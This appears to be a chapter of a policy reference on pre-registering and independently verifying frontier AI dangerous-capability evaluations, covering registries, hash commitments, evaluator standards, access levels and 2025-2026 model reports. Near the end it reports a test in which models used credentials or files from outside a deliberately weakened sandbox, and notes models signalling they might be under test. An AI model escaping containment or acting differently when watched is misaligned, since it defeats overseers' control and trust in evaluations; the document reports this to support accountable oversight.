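A private plan can stop a team from fooling itself, but it proves nothing to outsiders unless someone outside the team can confirm what it said and when. PREP-Eval asks for a time-stamped deposit but doesn't specify who would hold it. That choice affects how much outsiders can check and how easily a developer could cheat.

### Four ways to date a plan

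The simplest place to register a protocol is a public repository. The Open Science Framework (OSF), a free service for researchers, records the date of a registration, locks the text and lets anyone read it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that OSF holds more than 100,000 public registrations and that ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of medical trials, holds over half a million. A developer testing for chemical or biological dangers would have to leave its test questions out of a public protocol.

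A private or delayed registration has the same kind of time stamp, but the public can't read it at first. AsPredicted, a service for short registrations, lets researchers keep theirs private. OSF lets them set an embargo, after which the plan becomes public.

In a sealed deposit, the team gives the full plan to a government institute, a regulator or an auditor, which can read it and vouch for the date. The public learns only what the holder releases, which may be very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office had declined to produce key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them.

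The last method is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of its plan, keep the plan secret, and release it later so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

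Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment must be binding, so that its maker can't later swap in a different message, and hiding, so that the published string reveals nothing about the message. A plain hash of a short plan may not hide it. If outsiders know everything in the plan except a whole-number threshold between 0% and 100%, they can compute all 101 possible hashes and see which one matches. Commitment schemes therefore mix in a random value, which the developer keeps secret until it releases the plan.

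The table shows how each method handles three ways of cheating: running the test before registering, registering many plans and citing the one that worked, and registering a plan so vague that any result fits it.

| Method | What outsiders see | Testing first | Many plans | Vague plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository | The whole plan, from the start | No protection | Anyone can look for the others | Anyone can object |
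| Private or delayed registration | Nothing until release | No protection | Hidden, though some services block near-duplicates | Visible only on release |
| Sealed deposit | Whatever the holder releases | The holder can demand changes, or check when testers got the model | The holder can count them | The holder can reject it |
| Published hash | A date and a string of characters | No protection | Hidden, unless the owner has to reveal the file behind every hash | Visible only on release |

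Private registration makes it easy to register many plans. A model whose true score is exactly at Apex 2.7's 60% threshold has a 3.3% chance of passing the 48-question test. If the developer registers 20 plans with different prompts, and the results are independent, the model will pass under at least one plan about 49% of the time. The developer can publish that plan, with its genuine time stamp, and keep the other 19 private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, but a determined developer could word the plans differently.

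A vague plan does little to limit what a developer can report. If the developer registers that it will "assess biological misuse risk using suitable benchmarks", it could report either 47.3% or 63.7% for Apex 2.7 and still be following its plan. A precise plan can be just as useless if nobody compares it with the report. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists undocumented departures from a registered design as a threat to a study because they undermine the purpose of registering.

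Testing before registering is the hardest to detect, because a time stamp proves only that the plan existed on a certain date. For example, Gringras and Salahshoor used OSF to register their audit of academic papers, and they report that the time stamp is earlier than the posting of their paper. That shows the plan came before publication, but not before the analysis. To show that a plan came before the analysis, a team has to register it before an event that the test depends on and that someone else can date, such as when an evaluator receives the model, when a new model is released, or when the developer's model is first given the questions.

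### Registering before access to the model

The UK AI Security Institute already pre-registers, as the international guide uses the term. It approves its experiments and a draft report before staff start setting up the model. Research directors and outside advisers can comment on the plan.

The plan covers the risk model, tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis. It also sets out the form of the results, including the headline claims staff expect to make. It includes rules for elicitation but not the final prompts, settings and tools, which staff choose once they have access.

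The Institute does this so that staff can agree early on what the report will look like, have less to do in a short testing window, and have time for quality checks. Its stated aims don't include convincing outsiders, and it doesn't mention depositing the plans anywhere public, so readers of its reports have to trust that each plan was written before testing began. The Institute could easily fix this by publishing a hash of each plan on the day it is approved. The developer knows when it granted access and could confirm that the hash was published before that.

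A developer that tests its own model has no such witness. Its staff can run the model as soon as training ends, and they can run earlier versions before then.

### Registering for a model nobody has released

Thomas and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities, tie the final analysis to a model's public release. They worry that researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts, may adjust the prompt until the labels support the claim they want. Under their protocol, a researcher works out the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model that comes out. Nobody outside the company that built that model can have tuned a prompt on it before its release.

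They tried this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The right answer was always a person, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models looked at 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

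| Test | Manipulated results | Still worked on the next model | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 | 72.7% |
| The researchers' own registered run, both tasks (included above) | 7 | 1 | 85.7% |

They registered the plan for their own run on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify.

The food diary figure is less impressive than it looks because the threshold, picking the second day at least 53 times out of 100, was low. A model guessing at random would meet it about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations (24%) met the threshold, and 27% of those met it again on the next model. A prompt that had worked once was therefore hardly more likely to work again than any other prompt, which suggests that many of the 44 were luck. Any fresh test would screen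 out most lucky results.

The peer reviews are more informative about prompts that actually bias a model. Only 23 of 197 combinations (12%) crossed the threshold, but six of those (26%) crossed it again, so some prompts seem to bias successive models in the same direction. Six repeats are only weak evidence of this.

Thomas and colleagues argue that using a newer model, which may be harder to manipulate, does not replace registration. Four of the six models released after their registration still had at least one combination that crossed the bar, so a researcher who was free to search would have found it. The protocol would also have added little delay, since someone registering on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a qualifying model. In simulations with real effects added to the food diaries, the next model detected them about as often as a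 second run of the same model did.

Registering a protocol before a model's release suits academic studies and independent benchmarks better than a developer's own release tests. The developer has the model well before the public does, so a registration that predates the release doesn't show that its staff hadn't already run the tests. The protocol also guards against false positives, while the main worry in a test meant to rule out a capability is a score that is too low. A prompt that staff tuned on last year's model may draw out less of what the new one can do, and the developer would have no reason to object to the low score.

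### Vaccaro's template and a second deposit

Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, proposes a registration template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, such as studies of how they negotiate or play economic games. To show why one is needed, she ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen just before. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Results ranged from below zero to above one on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could have picked three models that behaved like people and reported a consistent finding without readers knowing about the other results.

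In the template, researchers give the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, and the rule for handling refusals. If an AI model grades the answers, they also give its prompt and version. Researchers who plan to check their result across several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report them all. They also attest that data collection hasn't started and disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots.

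Vaccaro argues that pre-registration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because the low cost makes it easy to search for a convenient result. She adds that researchers who review published studies now widely register their plans, although anyone could redo their analysis for almost nothing.

A harder objection is that a researcher could try many versions and then register only the one that worked. Vaccaro's answer is to have researchers disclose their pilot history. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier, especially if they also have to share their raw outputs. This would deter a frontier developer less, because it would keep many of its outputs private. Someone with access to the company's run logs would have to check the history.

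Registering every prompt word for word also seems to rule out the trial and error that elicitation needs. Vaccaro allows for registration in stages, with the rules for later stages fixed at the start. An older protocol for machine learning studies has researchers register the problem, data, metrics and baselines before training, then the method after training but before they open the test data. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post by one of the protocol's designers, describes a trial with six PhD students. Three said that if their test results had been disappointing, they would have taken steps that could invalidate the results, such as retuning the model and testing it again. The designer concedes that the protocol is "still an honor system".

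Registering the protocol in two stages would suit a frontier evaluation well. Before receiving the model, the team would register the questions, threshold, decision rule and elicitation budget. After tuning on practice questions, it would register the final prompts and tools before running the real test. The UK institute's plans already resemble the first stage.

### Keeping the questions out of reach

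A team can't run a test early if it doesn't have the questions. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it describes as volunteer testing on blind data in a sequestered environment, meaning one that keeps test data from developers (NIST, 2026). According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, data providers submit datasets that the public can't access, each with a suitable task, and developers submit their models. NIST supplies the metrics and scoring. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the first evaluations are due to start in August.

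Under this arrangement, developers can't tune their models on the questions or choose the metric after seeing the scores. But AITE is voluntary, and its first tasks don't test for dangerous capabilities. Testing every model with the same set-up may also draw out less of a model's capability than a determined attacker would. The operator of such a service should publish the result for every version a developer submits. Otherwise, developers could submit several versions and advertise whichever score suits them, as Meta could with its private variants on Chatbot Arena.

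DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses, is a closer match for ChemBio tests. Scale AI, a data and testing company, built it with the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026 that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models on it, and that the best scored roughly 67%. A Scale executive said the company had held the data back so that models could not have seen it.

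If the questions are secret, an evaluator may not want to send them to a developer's servers, and a developer won't want to hand over its weights. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot to solve this problem (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the method, which combines software that limits what each side can see with hardware that encrypts the computer's memory. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, on a private version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and on private prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute about content that is harmful in Singapore. A system like this could also record which model ran on which questions and when, so that a third party could match a test to its registered plan.

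### Who has registered anything

Most published registrations cover research about AI, such as the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor and the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, rather than tests that decide whether a model is released. The registration closest to a frontier evaluation is for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which an independent non-profit ran. No frontier developer appears to have published a registration for any of its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

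Benchmark registration also seems rare. *Evaluation Cards*, which gathers public evaluation results into one database, includes a field for a registration link, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The database draws on existing sources, so it would miss a registration that none of them linked to. If registration were common, though, some links would have appeared.

PRML is a working tool for hash commitments. Its author describes it in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects. Before a run, the evaluator fills in nine fields, including the metric, dataset and threshold. The software hashes the file and gets a time stamp from an independent authority, and anyone can later check the receipt offline. The author claims only that the tool proves the threshold was set before the date on the stamp. It doesn't yet link the commitment to the run itself, so an evaluator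 could still run the test before making the commitment. Building that link is the largest item in the appeal's budget.

The author also reports that hardly anyone has adopted independently checkable commitments of this kind. One assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may satisfy the firm's client, but the public cannot check it. The author read 29 case studies from a Singapore programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only three. The author has an interest in finding such gaps, though the count for each document is public.

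*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that evaluators commit to their results on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, before revealing them. In a pilot, AI graders changed some of their scores after the researchers lifted the blinding. A blockchain would make it hard to backdate a commitment, but it would not check whether the hashed result was honest.

### What a registry would need

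No public registry for frontier model evaluations appears to exist as of early October 2026. A developer could register a protocol on OSF or AsPredicted, but neither would require the details that matter most for a rule-out test, or make the developer report the result.

A dedicated registry would first need to give each evaluation a number, which the developer should print in the model report, as medical papers print a trial's registration number. Each model needs a number too, because a name like Apex 2.7 covers many versions. A commitment to the exact weights tested would let an auditor check whether the developer later released something different. The developer should make that commitment before it sees any of the questions, because otherwise it could train the model to pass.

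A registry with required fields would keep out vague plans. Thomas and colleagues adapted AsPredicted's eight-question form for studies that use language models, adding fields for the rule for choosing the model, the full prompts and settings, and the treatment of invalid answers. Their form is a good start, but it doesn't cover how hard staff will try to bring out the model's abilities. For a rule-out test, the registry should also include fields for the elicitation budget, the pilot history and the decision that would follow each possible result.

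The registry would also need to require developers to post results by a deadline, even for tests they abandoned. US law already requires this for many medical trials. Without such a rule, a developer could register 20 plans and report on only one. Even a voluntary registry could list plans with overdue results, and journalists and regulators could ask why they were missing.

Part of each plan would have to stay secret, so the registry could combine the methods. For Apex 2.7, a public entry would list the 60% threshold, the number of questions, the two scores the developer had promised to report, and a hash of the full plan. A government institute or an auditor would hold the full plan with the questions. If the developer then published only the 47.3% score, any reader could see that the best-of-five score was missing.

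The EU AI Office could hold the sealed part, since it already receives safety frameworks and reports from companies that signed the Code of Practice. It would need enough staff to compare each report with its plan. It should also publish a list of the plans it holds, so outsiders can ask about any that never led to a report.

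## What standards do independent evaluators apply to themselves?

Some planned evaluations may never be reported because the evaluator is not free to publish. Independent evaluators test unreleased models under agreements with the developers. Brundage and colleagues report that the terms are usually set case by case and rarely made public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some evaluators have written rules for themselves and for the companies that give them access.

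### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Its standard, AEF-1 (2025), sets "minimum operating conditions" for third-party evaluations. The organisers promised a new standard for independent evaluations in *AI Evaluator Forum*, the announcement of the network's launch event. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, hosted the launch, with speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), among others.

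AEF-1 has 26 authors, including staff of METR, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI, and five of the eight people who wrote STREAM. Helping to write a standard is a weaker commitment than adopting it. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose virology test OpenAI used on o3, has also adopted AEF-1, and its published principles describe how it meets the main requirements.

- **Sufficient access and resources.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, and reports publicly if its access was too limited to judge the model.
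- **Few conflicts of interest.** It sometimes takes money from companies to cover its costs, but never a payment that depends on the result. Its public reports disclose whether it was paid.
- **Control of the analysis.** It chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and wording of its public reports.
- **Transparent methods and results.** It publishes its scores, the tests, tools and settings it used, the model versions it had and how long it had them.
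- **Protection of sensitive information.** It withholds material that could help an attacker, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

These rules mostly concern the relationship between evaluator and developer, while PREP-Eval covers the design of the test and STREAM covers the developer's report. SecureBio's principles do not commit it to registering a plan. Controlling the analysis protects its findings from a developer's pressure, but the choices SecureBio makes after seeing the scores could still bias them.

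### What SecureBio can publish

SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and it published its own report on the GPT-5.5 assessment. It publishes separately from developers so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

The developer sees the report first and can ask for confidential business information to be removed. It cannot have results removed for being unfavourable or for showing what the model can do. If SecureBio had tested the fictional Apex 2.7 and obtained both the 47.3% and the 63.7% scores, the developer could not have the 63.7% score deleted. If the developer had supplied the scaffolding, though, it could call the details a trade secret. Without those details, readers would know that the model had crossed the 60% line, but could not judge whether an attacker could build similar software. SecureBio would have to tell them whether that omission mattered.

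The principles do not specify who decides when a detail is both confidential and unfavourable. SecureBio's promise to publish a report or a shorter statement also applies only where it considers public disclosure appropriate.

To keep its questions out of training data, SecureBio bars companies from training on its tests and adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find. It also keeps a holdout set of questions that no outsider sees, and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the shared questions. If both sets are equally hard, a much higher score on the shared questions suggests that they were in the model's training data.

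Comparing a model's scores on shared and held-out questions requires a lot of questions. If a model scored 70% on 100 shared questions and 55% on 50 held-out ones, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of statistical significance.

SecureBio also reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't tune their models on particular tasks. NIST's draft guide includes the option of publishing results for each question. Reporting only overall statistics is safer for a private test of dangerous knowledge, but outsiders then can't recalculate the confidence intervals.

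### Three levels of access

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Like the EU Code's "appropriate" access, this leaves a lot to negotiation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make it more concrete in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider access to the model, information about it, and time to test it separately, then combine all three into levels.

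| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Query it, including a version without refusal training; switch filters off; read its written reasoning | Also fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data, change how it samples answers, and see the probability of each token | Also view and change its internal states, and test its safety filters separately |
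| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | Also deployment settings and a detailed account of the internal test methods | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |
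| Matching term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

Deeper access to a model, such as seeing its token probabilities, can make a result more precise. Suppose Apex 2.7's 48 questions were multiple-choice. An evaluator who sees only the answers must ask each question many times to learn how often the model gets it right. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can ask each question once and get a score as precise as unlimited attempts would give. This works poorly when the model reasons at length before answering, because each line of reasoning can lead to different probabilities.

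Evaluators often have much less time than the table suggests. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Those arrangements did not meet even Level 1. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample report, six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. An outside team of the same size with one week would have little chance to rerun failures or build its own scaffolding.

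A rushed evaluator tends to find a lower score, so a statement that independent testers also found the model below a rule-out threshold means little unless it includes how many days they had. But during a longer test of 20 business days, the model may change so much that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

More information can only partly make up for less access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data. Information can also be hard to check. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but such an assurance requires the evaluator to trust the developer.

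Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator with token probabilities might work out a model's size, and one with an unrestricted version of the model could misuse it. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, using temporary accounts and signing non-disclosure agreements. They think Level 2 is already feasible. They consider Level 3 more speculative because they know of outsiders who have tested open models with that access, but none who have tested closed ones.

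They matched the levels to the EU Code by their own interpretation, and based the levels on public information about what companies provide. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, also calls for shared access tiers in a paper that Google supported. EU officials may go further for the Commission's own evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed the proposal, draft rules would count model weights, hosting infrastructure and every kind of access that a provider's employees have as technical means for testing a model.

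### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with full access to one model still can't tell whether the company is hiding an unfavourable test of another. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can support.

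Level 1 is the peak of current practice and the recommended baseline for frontier AI generally. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of the company's risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

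Auditors would list the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse when those assumptions stopped holding. For example, an audit that cleared Apex 2.7 might assume that nobody had better scaffolding than the auditors. If somebody later published much better scaffolding, the developer could no longer cite the audit. Barnett and Thiergart's call for developers to declare their assumptions has a similar purpose, but an expiry rule also covers what happens after release.

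Registering a protocol is not among the eight design principles in the paper's summary. The closest is a standardised, traceable process in which auditors can choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. This is compatible with registration if auditors deposit a starting plan and log each change.

Brundage and colleagues go beyond SecureBio's principles on conflicts of interest. They want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

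These proposals address a problem that SecureBio's rule on payments doesn't solve. Even when an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result, the company paying it can hire someone else next time. An evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release, so it has a reason to soften its criticism.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members providing the first money. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but as a group they would still rely on the industry, so it would matter a lot who chose them. Donations raise similar questions. AVERI, where Brundage works, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and The Decoder reported that its donors included employees of leading AI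 companies. Brundage presented their support as a sign that insiders want more accountability.

### The developers' account

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described third-party assessments from the companies' side. It set out approaches that its members had used or considered, and did not present them as standards. It sorts the work by purpose:

- In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own evaluation. They might rerun part of the Apex 2.7 test, review whether its questions measure the right skill, or examine the reasoning from the scores to the release decision.
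- In robustness work, outsiders use their own methods to measure the model's abilities or try to break its safeguards.
- In supplementation, outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff, for example by writing microbiology questions.

The last of these mostly helps the developer rather than checking its claims. A model report that says only that outside experts "contributed to" an evaluation could mean any of the three.

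The Frontier Model Forum agrees with the evaluators on several points. It wants assessors to exercise independent judgement, document their methods and be open about uncertainty, and it lets them choose their own methods in robustness work. It also thinks reviews of a test's design are most valuable early, while the developer can still change it. If the reviewers kept a dated copy of the design, they would have something close to the sealed deposit that PREP-Eval allows.

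Agreement between the evaluators' own texts is weaker evidence of consensus because the same people wrote many of them. Twelve of AEF-1's 26 authors also contributed to the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues, and one of them, Aidan Homewood of GovAI, helped write the access levels.

The two sides differ most clearly on access. The Forum wants assessors to receive "the minimum information necessary", wants training data and weights protected, and expects assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they get any. It says that a model version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". SecureBio routinely requests such a version, and Charnock and colleagues include one even in Level 1. The evaluators have the better case when a test is meant to rule out a capability.

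They also differ on who counts as independent. The Forum lets a company's own staff do open-ended robustness assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues require third parties. An internal team may know the model better and find more faults, but outsiders can't easily tell how separate it is.

Timing is another difference. The Forum describes developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" but sets no minimum period, so a developer could follow this advice and still offer an evaluator only three days.

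The Forum's report does not address whether an assessor may publish its findings. It calls for comprehensive reporting of results without specifying who should receive them, so an assessor could have every quality the Forum lists and still be barred by contract from publishing. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and SecureBio limits developers to identifying confidential information. METR was able to publish its three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some agreements clearly allow evaluators to publish awkward findings. Readers can't tell how many other evaluators have that freedom. Developers could show them by publishing the relevant clause of each agreement, which would be unlikely to reveal anything dangerous or commercially sensitive.

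## Have frontier developers adopted the standards?

Following a reporting standard would be a sign that a developer accepts outside scrutiny, as would publishing the terms of its agreements with evaluators. A developer can endorse a standard by announcing that its reports will follow it. It can also meet some of the requirements, perhaps without having read the standard. Full compliance is much harder, because under STREAM it requires full marks on every applicable criterion.

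By late 2026, the largest US developers were doing part of what STREAM and PREP-Eval call for. None appears to have announced that it follows either standard, and listing one in a system card's references would not count as such an announcement. No model report is known to comply fully with STREAM.

### Missing and thin reports in 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model report. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit the year before (Fortune, 2025). Google then published a short model card. Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief and that AI safety experts criticised it too.

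OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that spring with no safety report. It said the model was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which its own safety evaluation had found could pose some risks. A company that decides for itself which models count as frontier models can avoid a reporting standard without breaking it. California's SB 53 makes this harder because it defines the companies it covers partly by how much computing they use for training.

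Human uplift studies were rarer still. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial from only Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic disclosed a good deal about the method, but with groups that small, one unusually good or bad plan can noticeably shift a group's average.

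### Three reports scored against STREAM

Reed and colleagues provide the main evidence on how model reports compare with STREAM. They examined OpenAI's report on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). STREAM came out in August, so none of these reports could have followed it. The results are therefore a baseline for judging later reports and don't show that any developer rejected the standard.

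For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently checked each criterion and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then sent each company's safety team a summary, invited objections, and considered any they received before finalising the scores.

The sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it is. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies had published either no report on their flagship model or too little about ChemBio tests to allow a comparison.

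| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of laboratory biology tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, on virology and on knowledge relevant to weapons | 5 of 19 |

The researchers also looked for the best treatment of each criterion in any of the three reports. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, the best treatment met it only partly, and no report met the remaining seven. Developers could have improved a lot by copying one another, but even a report that combined the best treatment of every criterion would have scored only 12 out of 23, counting each partly met criterion as half a point.

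Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's virology test but disclosed different things about it. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labelled intervals. Their reports show that it was feasible to disclose either one.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Without human scores, readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether that was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took that test in a harder format.

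OpenAI also used the easier format, which may be why o3 and o1 tied in virology until SecureBio retested them. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might not separate the two models. It did clearly explain its change to ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

The seven criteria that nobody met included publishing an example question, giving full details of elicitation, and stating concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last two omissions are more serious for a rule-out test, because readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation, or whether any result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

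Example questions would be much easier to add. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" about steps in making a weapon. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning, or how detailed the answers had to be, but one redacted example would have made both clear. The small number of questions is a separate limitation, since a score of 60% on 33 questions has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

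### What the 2026 reports contain

Model reports have become longer since then. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had 122 pages, with 36 on frontier risks and two on external evaluations. In October 2026, Google published a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 14-page model card.

Longer documents don't always make results easier to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of both documents, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with different older Gemini models on different measures so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users, rather than a dangerous capability. He is one critic and did not count how often this happened.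 STREAM partly guards against the problem by requiring developers that have no human scores to explain the comparison they use instead.

Other examples of reporting practice come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and Meta's account of testing its Muse Spark model. Two more come from secondary accounts, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

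The table compares these examples with the standards. The comparison is this reference's own interpretation, not a STREAM score. The last column lists everything a developer needs for full credit or registration, including anything its report already contains.

| Item | Example from 2026 | What the standards ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Anthropic used more than 1,800 scenarios to test for escapes from a restricted environment, according to Help Net Security. | The number of items used, if it differs from the whole test |
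| Runs and uncertainty | Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's election integrity results as slightly below Opus 5's but within the margin of error. | The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| Model version and safeguards | Meta tested Muse Spark before and after it applied protections. | The exact version and the active safeguards for each test |
| Elicitation | Google has a section on elicitation and another on deliberate underperformance. | Prompts, sampling, tools and limits, and how staff arrived at them |
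| Thresholds | OpenAI groups its biological tests by the risk level they help it assess. | A threshold for each test, the reason for it, and whether it came before the results |
| Pre-registration | No developer appears to have publicly registered such a test. | A dated plan, and a final report that explains every change |

#### Anthropic

The escape test is one of the better documented examples. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and gave them problems, most of which could be solved only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

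If the scenarios are independent of one another, a rate near 3% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 amounts to about four scenarios and could easily be luck, but the fall from 21% is too large to be explained that way. A larger sample wouldn't show what caused the fall. Both versions of the 5.2 model were more likely than other recent Claude models to indicate that they might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

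Anthropic's conclusions about biological weapons rely partly on a comparison with an earlier model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

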